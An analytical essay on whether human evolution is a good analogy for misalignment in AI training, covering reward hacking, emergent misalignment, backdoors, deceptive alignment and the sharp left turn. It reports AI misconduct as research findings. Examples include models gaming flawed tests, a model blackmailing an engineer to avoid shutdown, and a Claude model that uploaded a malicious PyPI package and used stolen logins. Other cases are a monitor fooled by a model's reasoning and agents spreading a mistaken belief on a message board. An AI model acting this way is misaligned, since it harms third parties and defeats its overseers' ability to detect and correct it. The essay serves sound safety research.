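Ngo and colleagues doubt that supervisors can always judge what they are scoring. They mention a simulated claw that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. If supervisors penalize the tricks they notice, they can't easily tell whether the system has improved or has learned which tricks go unnoticed.

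Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is an answer, $r^\star$ is how good the answer is by the developers' standards, and $\tilde r$ is the score it gets. Suppose an honest answer that admits uncertainty is worth 8 points but raters give it 6, while a confident bluff is worth 2 but they give it 7. Training will then favour the bluff. This is called reward hacking, and the more precisely and persistently training follows the score, the more bluffing it produces. Developers can replace the raters with automatic checks, such as tests that a computer program has to pass. But as Wang and colleagues point out, these checks usually cover only the final result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn full marks.

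Reward hacking and mismatched goals are different problems, but recent experiments connect them by showing that faulty scoring on one kind of task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

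Reward hacking can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) built a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. It gave the model hints about these tricks and, for comparison, trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed. It also tried to limit the damage by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that described such tricks as compatible with being a well-aligned AI system, but the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Telling a model that a loophole is harmless seems to be a poor substitute for closing it, which changes what training rewards.

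In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results from a simulated cyberattack modelled on an earlier incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers gave each model a task it could complete only by breaking into an internal system, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using a stolen password-like token to read private data. None of the eight standard Claude models they tested carried out the attack. They had also deliberately trained a version of one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

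This comparison is directly relevant to the choice of what to reward, because Opus 4.8 itself never attacked. It supports optimism to the extent that developers decide what to reward, and their decisions evidently make a large difference. But it also means that careless rewards on some tasks can cause harm well beyond those tasks. Evolution's criterion had no such loophole, because an organism can't fake having descendants.

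Continuous scoring doesn't fix a bad criterion. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid-based safety tests, designed for older AI systems, to language models. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct the models' reward hacking. The study attributes the problem to capable models optimizing flawed scores, and suggests that better credit assignment alone may not solve it. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction in which training moves a model's parameters changes much more when the model is learning to hack. By keeping updates close to the directions seen in clean training, they delayed shortcuts on mathematics problems and preserved more of the model's real ability. The method needs some clean training to copy, so developers already have to know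 what a good run looks like.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, from reward-seeking, in which a model adapts its behaviour to whatever it believes will earn a reward. A model might learn the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without any general tendency to seek rewards. Reward-seeking is closer to what the evolution argument predicts, because it is a learned goal that can produce perfect behaviour in training. OpenAI researchers add that a model may seek rewards for their own sake or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The second case would be deceptive alignment.

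### When the checks miss it

The classic experiment on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct, used key-collecting agents in 2022. The researchers wanted the agents to open boxes and rewarded this correctly throughout training. But they didn't search for failures during training, which never included a world with more keys than boxes. The agents were tiny by present standards, and developers who knew about the problem could have fixed it by adding such worlds. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it shows that goal misgeneralization can happen under gradient descent but not how often it happens in language models that developers test extensively.

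Experiments with language models show some of what such testing can miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied whether good training data can remove the emergent misalignment that bad data causes. They made up 6,000 recipes, half for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and half for ordinary dishes without one, and trained models on various mixtures. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

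They found much larger effects when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models standard questions, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with code formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
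| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Later training on good data can fail to remove misalignment that a model learned from bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a question resembled the insecure code. Inoculation prompting is another approach, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to do it unprompted. This also worked on the standard tests, but instructions of a similar form could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite.

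These results are relevant to developers who search for failures and then train models to correct them. Correction usefully reduced misalignment overall, but it also taught the models to behave one way in most situations and another in situations that looked like the bad data. A developer who didn't think to test code formatting would see an almost perfect score, even though the models weren't necessarily hiding anything. The experiments were small, and the researchers trained the models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so the rates may differ in the training of commercial models.

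Deceptive alignment would be harder to detect because the system would be watching for tests. Ngo and colleagues point out that deceptive alignment requires long-term planning, since a short-sighted system with the same wrong goal would act on it during training, and training would then change the system.

Some parts of deceptive alignment have precedents. Ngo and colleagues mention computer programs that copied themselves and mutated in an artificial world. The programs evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them, stopped an unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. This is a problem for the breeding analogy, because it shows that selection can produce something that passes a test without any understanding of why it should. In a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger, researchers trained language models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated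 deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. Training may therefore fail to remove such a strategy, but the researchers had put it there themselves, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it.

Developers have made their searches more thorough since then. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Nothing in human evolution resembles this kind of inspection,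 though developers can't tell from the number of problems found how many remain.

### Claude's conduct in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment also covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

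In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with stronger clues that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

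Anthropic calls this misaligned behaviour and attributes it to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. But it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The incidents are therefore not examples of deceptive alignment, and they only partly resemble the human case. The models pursued roughly the goals they were given but gave too little weight to everything else.

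Claude's training resembles evolution in that behavior learned in one environment can carry over to a different one. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, where a made-up credit card number harms nobody. In some flawed training tasks, the intended solution wasn't available, and models guessed passwords or invented data while reasoning that none of it was real. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Anthropic suggests that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, a habit that was harmless in training became harmful outside it, much as the human taste for sugar became harmful outside the environment where it evolved. However, Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, though they should have if training had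 been steadily rewarding them.

The clearest evidence about supervision comes from Anthropic's training of Mythos 5. Anthropic had developed tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, in which a model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version with a few of these tasks, and another with none of them and a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now regrets. Researchers later took a copy from the middle of training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. Its score for biased reasoning, on a ten-point scale where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

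This experiment supports the optimist's view of choosing what to reward more directly than any comparison with dogs, because the researchers changed what training rewarded and the behaviour changed with it. Newer models also did better in a simulation of the incident. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Those rates are still high, although the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after concluding, correctly, that the environment was fake. The episode also shows that developers can choose badly, since Anthropic had the better tasks available and left them out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

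The assessment is less encouraging about detection. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that checks records of Claude's work for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Continuous scoring is of limited use if the system's reasoning can mislead the scorer.

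Anthropic's search for failures had also missed the problem. Before the incidents, its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic has since added one to its standard tests and says that other gaps probably remain.

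## Timescales and cultural transmission

AI developers can change what they reward and see the effect on a model within the same training run. Selection takes generations to make a comparable correction, so people often say that evolution and AI training work on different timescales. That phrase covers several gaps of very different sizes. The table gives rough figures for the outer loop, the slow process that shapes a learner (selection for humans, training for a language model).

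| Measure | Human evolution | Training a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | about 125,000 generations since early stone tools | more than a million steps |
| Information per update | a few bits, or dozens at best | perhaps tens of thousands of bits from text, far fewer from rewards |
| Delay between an act and its score | about 20 years | none for a predicted word, hours or more for a long task |
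| Updates since conditions changed | about three generations since the contraceptive pill | none for a released model, thousands if training resumes |

### Updates and what they teach

Human ancestors have made stone tools for at least 2.5 million years, or 125,000 generations of 20 years each. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith reports an informal estimate that a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million updates to train, which is only about eight times the number of generations. The comparison also depends on the starting point, since evolution had been shaping animal brains for hundreds of millions of years before anyone made a tool.

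Evolution and gradient descent differ much more in how much information each update carries. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, selection on human ancestors could gain only "a handful" of bits per generation. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* for the limits. A simple case shows why a limit exists. Suppose organisms reproduce without mating and half of the offspring survive to breed. Each offspring either survives or doesn't, so a generation supplies at most one bit. If a share $s$ survives, the limit is $\log_2(1/s)$ bits, or three bits when one offspring in eight survives.

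Mating raises the limit. Suppose a large population has 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad variant that are equally common. Organisms have 5,000 good variants on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half average about 5,040. If only that half breeds and mating shuffles the genes thoroughly, the next generation starts with an average of about 5,040. After about 200 generations, nearly every organism has nearly all the good variants. At one bit per gene, that is 10,000 bits, or about 50 per generation. Human evolution was presumably slower, because many deaths are due to chance and genes rarely act so independently.

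Dividing the amount of information a model has learned by the number of gradient descent updates gives the average amount learned per update. Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes. If only 1% of that storage held useful information and training took a million updates, each update would have supplied about 65,000 bits.

The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is much smaller when developers train a model on rewards than when they train it on text. If a batch contains 1,000 answers that each pass or fail, it supplies at most 1,000 bits. It supplies only about 80 if the model passes 1% of the time, because most of the failures are expected. Backpropagation spreads this information across every parameter but can't add to it.

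One argument for expecting deception is that far more goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour to gain power later than would lead it to score well for other reasons. Carlsmith answers this argument by counting bits. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ deceptive goals for every goal of the other kind. If each update provides one bit, halving the possibilities, 100 updates out of a million are enough to overcome the difference. Natural selection could do the same in 100 generations, or about 2,000 years, at one bit per generation. So a shortage of updates probably isn't why humans ended up with the wrong goal.

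But an update can rule out a goal only if that goal lowers the score. Carlsmith thinks deception may lower it slightly, because deciding to deceive takes computation. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in a row for each input and uses ten of them, about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to play along with training. He admits that other influences could easily outweigh a difference this small.

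### Delay and time to adapt

A child who feels pain can learn to avoid stubbing its toe after doing it once. The child imagined in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al.), who cares only about spreading its genes, would have to wait about twenty years to find out whether the injury mattered, and would then have trouble detecting the effect. Suppose a stubbed toe lowers someone's expected number of children by 0.0001, while other factors make that number vary between people with a standard deviation of about two. Detecting an effect of size $\delta$ in noise of size $\sigma$ takes very roughly $(\sigma/\delta)^2$ cases, which here means 400 million lives.

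A language model learning to predict text gets an immediate score for every word, so a proxy goal can't provide the faster feedback that Carlsmith mentions.

The delay grows again when developers train models on long tasks. An agent might work on a program for hours and earn a reward only if the program runs at the end. It would learn faster if it valued proxies for success, such as the number of tests passed so far. In this respect AI training is becoming more like evolution, although developers can shorten the delay by scoring intermediate steps.

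The weakest point in using humans as evidence is how little time they have had to adapt to new conditions. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, about three generations ago, so looking for fitness-seeking humans today is like judging a model three updates after its developers changed the training data. Suppose 1% of people carry a heritable trait that makes them have 10% more children than others even when contraception is available. After three generations, about 1.3% of people would have it, and it would take about 48 generations, nearly a thousand years, for the trait to reach half the population.

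A released model, however, usually gets no updates in its new conditions until its developers retrain it. Even a temporary mismatch can do lasting harm, as it did when the agent chopped down every tree.

### The sharp left turn

Humans went from stone tools to Moon landings far faster than selection could have redesigned their brains. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI would do something similar. He expects some team to build a system whose abilities carry over far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but whose good behaviour doesn't carry over with them. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

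Soares points out that humans reached the Moon without first going through many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks abilities generalize this well because the same lessons about how to think accurately can be learned from many different tasks. He thinks nothing comparable pulls AI systems towards the goals their developers intend. His human example is contraception, which people use even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

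He imagines a company that trains a system in video games to let certain characters switch it off, and finds that this works. Later the system becomes able to plan in the wider world and infers that being switched off would interfere with whatever goals it has. It then loses the habit it learned in the games, while its skill at planning keeps improving.

Soares mentions the objection that humans gained their power simply by inventing culture, which nothing already inside human culture could repeat. He declines to argue about it. He also concedes that people can foresee such problems and adjust their training methods, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had.

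### Pope's argument from culture

Quintin Pope took up that objection in 2023. He starts with the inner loop, the learning that a learner does itself after the outer loop has shaped it. On his account, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes reaches the next generation. If a brain updates twice per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every update that selection makes.

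Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns enters the lasting stock of knowledge, and that a brain update is worth no more than an update by selection. The gain is still

$$1.2 \times 10^9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

so culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as selection. Pope concludes that human brains could have improved smoothly and still produced a sudden leap, because so much learning had been going to waste. Pope describes this as the exploitation of "a one-time enormous resource inefficiency".

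He sees no similar waste in AI training. Developers spend most of their computation on training one large model. They start each new model from scratch, but it gets so much more computation than the last one that reusing the old work wouldn't produce a comparable jump. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. One used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that computation.

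Pope says that to repeat the human leap by the same route, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't need to worry that their cars will explode for the same reason.

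Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two models that developers trained with the same program on different data, because people today learn from birth in modern conditions. The contraception and ice cream examples, which usually treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, therefore don't show that one trained system changed its behaviour when its surroundings changed.

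This is a serious problem for the second premise of the evolution argument, at least when authors use it to predict what a finished model will do. It doesn't affect the weaker existence proof, because selection still favoured a program for building brains that, in a new environment, produced people who don't pursue fitness.

### Mowshowitz's response and Pope's rejoinder

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that knowing why something happened doesn't stop it from being evidence. If civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, he argued, everyone would count that as a reason to worry less about AI. Since neither happened, they should worry more. He also questioned Pope's conditions, saying that an inner learner could outpace its supervisors without a billionfold advantage, and that it would make no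 difference whether its developers had created it deliberately.

Mowshowitz thought the human leap could recur in another form. Pope had conceded that progress might become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thought this sounded just like people working out how to teach others and producing teaching material. He added that if fresh training on new data explains human behaviour, an AI system's goals will depend heavily on the details of its training, which he didn't find reassuring.

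Pope answered with probabilities. Let $G$ be the claim that some general tendency makes abilities outrun alignment, and let $E$ be the human leap. Evidence changes the odds on $G$ according to

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone is 20% confident in $G$, and $G$ would have made the human leap certain. If the leap had only a 1% chance without $G$, seeing it happen should raise their confidence to about 96%. If culture made the leap almost certain even without $G$, their confidence should stay at about 20%. Pope holds the second view. He could hardly imagine the slow, fitness-seeking civilization that Mowshowitz described, so he learned little from its absence.

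He also said that Mowshowitz had misread his conditions, which applied only to a leap by the same mechanism as the human one. He hadn't claimed that this was the only way AI systems could go wrong. He added that fast progress counts as a sharp left turn only if alignment breaks down at the same time. Mowshowitz accepted that if the human outcome was overdetermined, people should stop citing it and discuss the underlying mechanisms instead, but he still thought those mechanisms were a reason to expect trouble.

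Pope is right about the form of the inference, so the remaining question is whether the loss of what each generation learned, followed by cultural transmission, made the leap in human capabilities almost certain. Another critic objected that many animals also pass on what they learn, such as birds that teach their young how to find food. If passing on knowledge were enough, the critic argued, those species should have built civilizations too.

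In a simple model, each generation keeps a share $r$ of what the previous one knew and discovers an amount $L$ for itself. Knowledge then levels off at $L/(1-r)$, which is $2L$ for a species that keeps half of its knowledge, $10L$ for one that keeps 90%, and $100L$ for one that keeps 99%. If existing knowledge also makes new discoveries easier, there is a threshold beyond which knowledge doesn't level off. Birds might be well below that threshold and humans just above it.

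On this account, Pope can still claim that smooth changes in the brain could have had a sudden effect. The mechanism also becomes less specific to evolution, because any group of learners that keeps and extends its discoveries, including a group of AI systems, could cross such a threshold. Whether the AI systems' goals would become misaligned when they crossed it is a separate question.

### Byrnes's substitute for evolution

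*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, reviews the many such exchanges that followed *A central AI alignment problem*. He thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but leaves out that a growing culture also needs people to select the better ideas and keep building on them. For instance, scientists delete mistakes from textbooks, and the next generation learns from the corrected version. When Byrnes wrote, a released model could notice a mistake, but the correction was lost when the conversation ended.

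Byrnes added that AI systems hadn't yet proved any long-standing conjecture on their own, and warned that this might soon change, as it since has. But software can check whether a mathematical proof is right, and no such checker exists for law or military strategy. Byrnes thinks humans make progress in those fields partly through a general sense of which ideas fit together, and he expects future AI systems to acquire this sense too.

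He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, so he imagines a designer called Ev instead. She builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, sees them do well, and returns in 2025. By then, humans take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, use contraception, and explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house.

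The story avoids several of Pope's objections because Ev is a designer and each generation of her humans learns from scratch. She runs into difficulty because they keep changing their environment by inventing things she hadn't thought of. An AI system that makes discoveries could cause its developers the same difficulty.

But Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, and Byrnes calls the possibility of closer supervision a big deal. He also presents the optimists' reply that alignment may generalize further than abilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI system could learn that preference before it learned the biology. Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic because he doubts a preference learned in training would survive repeated changes in how the system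 understands the world. Humans offer some evidence for each side. They have kept many old preferences, such as love for their children, but they satisfy others in ways Ev would hardly recognize.

### Ideas that spread at the expense of genes

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses culture in a thought experiment where selection continues for much longer. He thinks it might produce people who pursue genetic fitness for its own sake, people who simply want as many children as possible, or people who have children to gain power for some long-term cause. The last would resemble deceptive alignment. He makes no firm prediction, and concedes that "cultural accumulation and memetic selection" are among the things that confound the comparison.

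Memetic selection is the spread of ideas and habits that tend to get copied, whatever their effect on the people who hold them. Suppose most people have just enough children to replace themselves, but members of a new religious order have half as many. If all of those children join and each member also converts one outsider, ten members in one generation become fifteen in the next, even though the order lowers its members' fitness.

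Culturally transmitted ideas can lead people to act against their genetic fitness even without the mismatched drives that the evolution argument depends on. But selection left people open to such ideas, and developers may also produce systems that other influences can redirect.

Carlsmith suspects that, given enough time, ideological groups that plan far ahead would dominate. If so, culture could eventually bring human behaviour closer to maximising fitness. Culture therefore confounds the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, because it could move behaviour either towards or away from maximising fitness.

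### Inner loops and culture in AI systems

Pope wrote before developers trained models to reason at length. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps that guide what it does next, while its parameters stay the same. It can try a method and switch to another if the first fails, so it has something like an inner loop. One reader asked whether this brought AI training closer to Pope's three conditions, and whether evolution was now a decent analogy.

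Training a reasoning model is closer to evolution, but a large gap remains. A model that writes 100,000 words or word fragments before it receives a reward takes 100,000 inner steps, about 12,000 times fewer than the 1.2 billion Pope estimates for a human generation. Another reader replied that developers can also score the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't act directly on what an organism thought during its life. A reasoning model also starts each problem with concepts of what people value, unlike a newborn.

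Without some form of memory, a model loses everything it worked out while reasoning when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost in Pope's account. Shared notes can preserve some of it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) discusses the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents used an improvised message board. One agent posted its findings there, along with a mistaken belief about how the evaluation worked. A later agent adopted both and organized other agents to help. Chassang calls this "memetic cultural transmission", although the reports he draws on don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. At least one agent read the board and refused to take part.

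Chassang also tested how rules might change as agents pass them on. He put 100 language-model agents in a simulated economy where they grew hops and barley, traded them to make beer, and either gave the beer to humans or used it to expand. Each agent followed a short written constitution and revised it based on what had happened. Agents that gave away less beer expanded faster.

When the constitutions included only an instruction to share, sharing quickly collapsed. It lasted longer when they also included a rule against trading with selfish partners. The best version relaxed that rule whenever sharing became rare, so that generous agents didn't cut themselves off from most of the market. Humans received 4,334 units of beer under this version, compared with 3,412 under the simplest trading rule, but sharing still declined.

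No gradient descent took place in this economy, so the agents' aims drifted without any flaw in how developers had trained them. But Chassang built in the pressure towards selfishness by making sharing costly. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that selection among AI systems doesn't by itself make them selfish or dangerous, since that depends on what the selection favours. A company that deletes notes encouraging theft and keeps notes about fixing bugs would apply a very different pressure. *Cognition spaces* (2026) expresses more concern about culture at large. It notes that ideas could once persist only in human minds and institutions, which tied them to human interests, and that language models now recombine them directly.

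Training new models on the output of older ones is probably the closest counterpart to human culture, because what one model learned can outlast it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats shared training data, designs and fine-tuning objectives as a kind of inheritance. In its simulations, no single safeguard kept deceptive beliefs from taking over without a large loss of performance, but a combination of safeguards reduced deception and improved performance. These results show what could happen under the simulations' assumptions.

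Pope considered this kind of feedback the riskier of his two routes to fast progress, because small effects might build up over many rounds in ways that are hard to predict. He still thought it manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mostly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and because there is no billionfold waste of learning for the new channel to recover. Mowshowitz thinks the process resembles culture closely enough to expect another leap.

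Even if he is right about the leap, the models' goals needn't fall behind their abilities. A model that learns from an older model's answers picks up habits as well as knowledge. Depending on the older model, those habits can include honesty or telling raters what they want to hear.

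## Whether the concessions together undercut the conclusions

Writers on AI risk use human evolution to support claims that vary widely in strength. The weakest is that training can produce a system whose learned goal differs from its training objective. A stronger claim is that we should expect such a mismatch by default, meaning with current methods and no special precautions. The strongest are that a mismatch is nearly certain, and that it will become apparent suddenly, when an AI system's abilities increase sharply as human abilities did. A difference between evolution and gradient descent can defeat one of these claims without affecting the others.

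### Possible mismatches

None of the five differences does much to rule out a mismatch. A difference could do that only if it made training score a system's reasons for acting as well as its actions. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each parameter and sets the parameters directly rather than through a genome, but neither difference has that effect. Supervision comes closest, because developers can look for situations in which a wrong goal leads to bad behaviour, but they would have to find every such situation to rule out a mismatch.

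Gradient descent has also produced mismatches, such as the agents that kept collecting useless keys. Those agents were very simple, so the human case still adds evidence that a mismatch can persist in creatures clever enough to understand the process that shaped them. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar point when he calls evolution our only example of an outer loop producing a general intelligence.

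When the pessimist says he has refuted the idea that training on a reward yields a system that pursues that reward, the sceptic in the dialogue calls the idea dumb and hopes he can talk people out of it. She thinks the result depends on what developers train for and how they do it. One of her examples is a network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers looked inside and found a genuine method for adding. The pessimist replies that arithmetic is a special case, because the simplest program that gets small sums right probably gets large ones right too. They agree that mismatches happen but disagree about whether anyone can predict them well enough to avoid them.

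### Mismatches by default

All five differences bear on how often mismatches happen, but several of them have the same cause. Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for a lifetime, whereas gradient descent changes the learner directly. The genome is a narrow channel because selection has to work through it. The timescale is long because a whole lifetime of learning passes between updates. Culture matters so much because the genome doesn't carry what each generation learned, so people had to pass it on some other way. Losing a little confidence in the comparison for each of these three differences therefore means counting much the same doubt three times.

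Credit assignment is partly separate from the narrowness of the genome as a channel. Evolution strategies do without backpropagation but still set a network's parameters directly, while the small "genome" networks combined gradient descent with a narrow channel. Human evolution had neither backpropagation nor a wide channel, and both limits made it hard for selection to adjust a particular motive. Supervision is the most independent of the five differences, since a breeder can carefully direct selection through the same kind of genome, and a careless developer can run gradient descent on a badly chosen score. The five differences therefore amount to roughly two doubts, that selection had little access to what people learned and that nobody was directing it.

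Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, develop the doubt about access. All three are founders of the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. They argue that nobody would expect to predict the network's quirks from the outer algorithm's objective alone, and that failing to do so is little evidence of how well one could predict them from the network's own training. They think gradient descent is more like learning within a human lifetime. Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too, and they take this to show that "you do get what you train for".

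The point about access is strong, and it makes human evolution poor evidence of how often gradient descent goes wrong. The lending example is weaker, because children also reject plenty of what their parents and teachers reward.

Lifetime learning also produces goals that differ from the training signal. The brain's reward system reinforces whatever led to pleasure, yet most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure and killed someone they loved. Rewarding experiences shaped their values, but they don't value reward above everything else. By the standard of the evolution argument this difference is a failure, but few people would want it fixed.

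"Mismatch by default" can therefore mean either that a trained system usually won't pursue its training objective for its own sake, or that it will usually pursue something its developers would object to. Human evolution and human learning both support the first claim. The case for AI risk depends on the second, and evolution is bad evidence for it because natural selection, unlike a developer, has no wishes that the result could go against.

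Unlike natural selection, breeders choose what to select for, and the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples where they still got results they didn't want. When people selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. A lack of supervision therefore can't fully explain such failures. The sceptic answers that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. She is right about the hens, since bullying is an obvious way for a hen to lay more eggs than the others in her coop. But AI developers have to think this carefully about thousands of tasks, and they have already made comparable mistakes.

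### Near certainty and sudden arrival

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Human evolution couldn't support so strong a conclusion even if it were a perfect model of AI training, because it is only one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from very few cases, gives the chance that something will happen next time if it has happened $s$ times out of $n$:

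$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one mismatch in one case gives a two-thirds probability that the next case will also be a mismatch. Reaching 99% would take 98 mismatches in a row, and evolution has produced only one species that builds computers. The rule assumes no earlier opinion about how common mismatches are, so it doesn't always apply, but it shows that a single example is weak evidence.

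Near certainty needs a different argument, and that argument is mostly a count of possible goals. The pessimist in the dialogue supposes that people could survive only if 100 bits of an AI's goals were right, which is one possibility in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The sceptic suspects that fewer bits would be enough. If ten were enough, the target would be one possibility in 1,024, which training could plausibly find. Neither figure depends on genes or generations, so conceding every difference from evolution doesn't affect this argument. It still has the weakness that training doesn't pick goals at random.

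The concessions weaken the claim of sudden arrival most. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the human leap came when culture began to preserve some of the learning that had been lost when each generation died. If he is right, the doubt about access removes most of the support for a similar leap in AI, even if it is counted only once.

Another critic gives a different reason to doubt that the human leap is a good guide to AI progress. Humans are vastly better than chimpanzees at building rockets, but selection never favoured rocket-building, or anything much like it, in chimpanzees. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees' lives depend on, but by much less. When a species' surroundings change, selection can quickly start favouring a skill it hadn't favoured before. AI companies, by contrast, have wanted general ability all along, so they have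 no comparable neglected skill to discover. This argument seems right about the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be slow, since AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without any such change in what developers want.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument about suddenness that doesn't use evolution. They say engineers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over, and that those methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range, and developers to be able to fix problems on the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

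That reply holds if the problems in the middle of the range resemble the ones at the end and the systems don't hide them. Human evolution can't help settle this, because nobody was trying to correct such problems in early humans.

### Counting each doubt once

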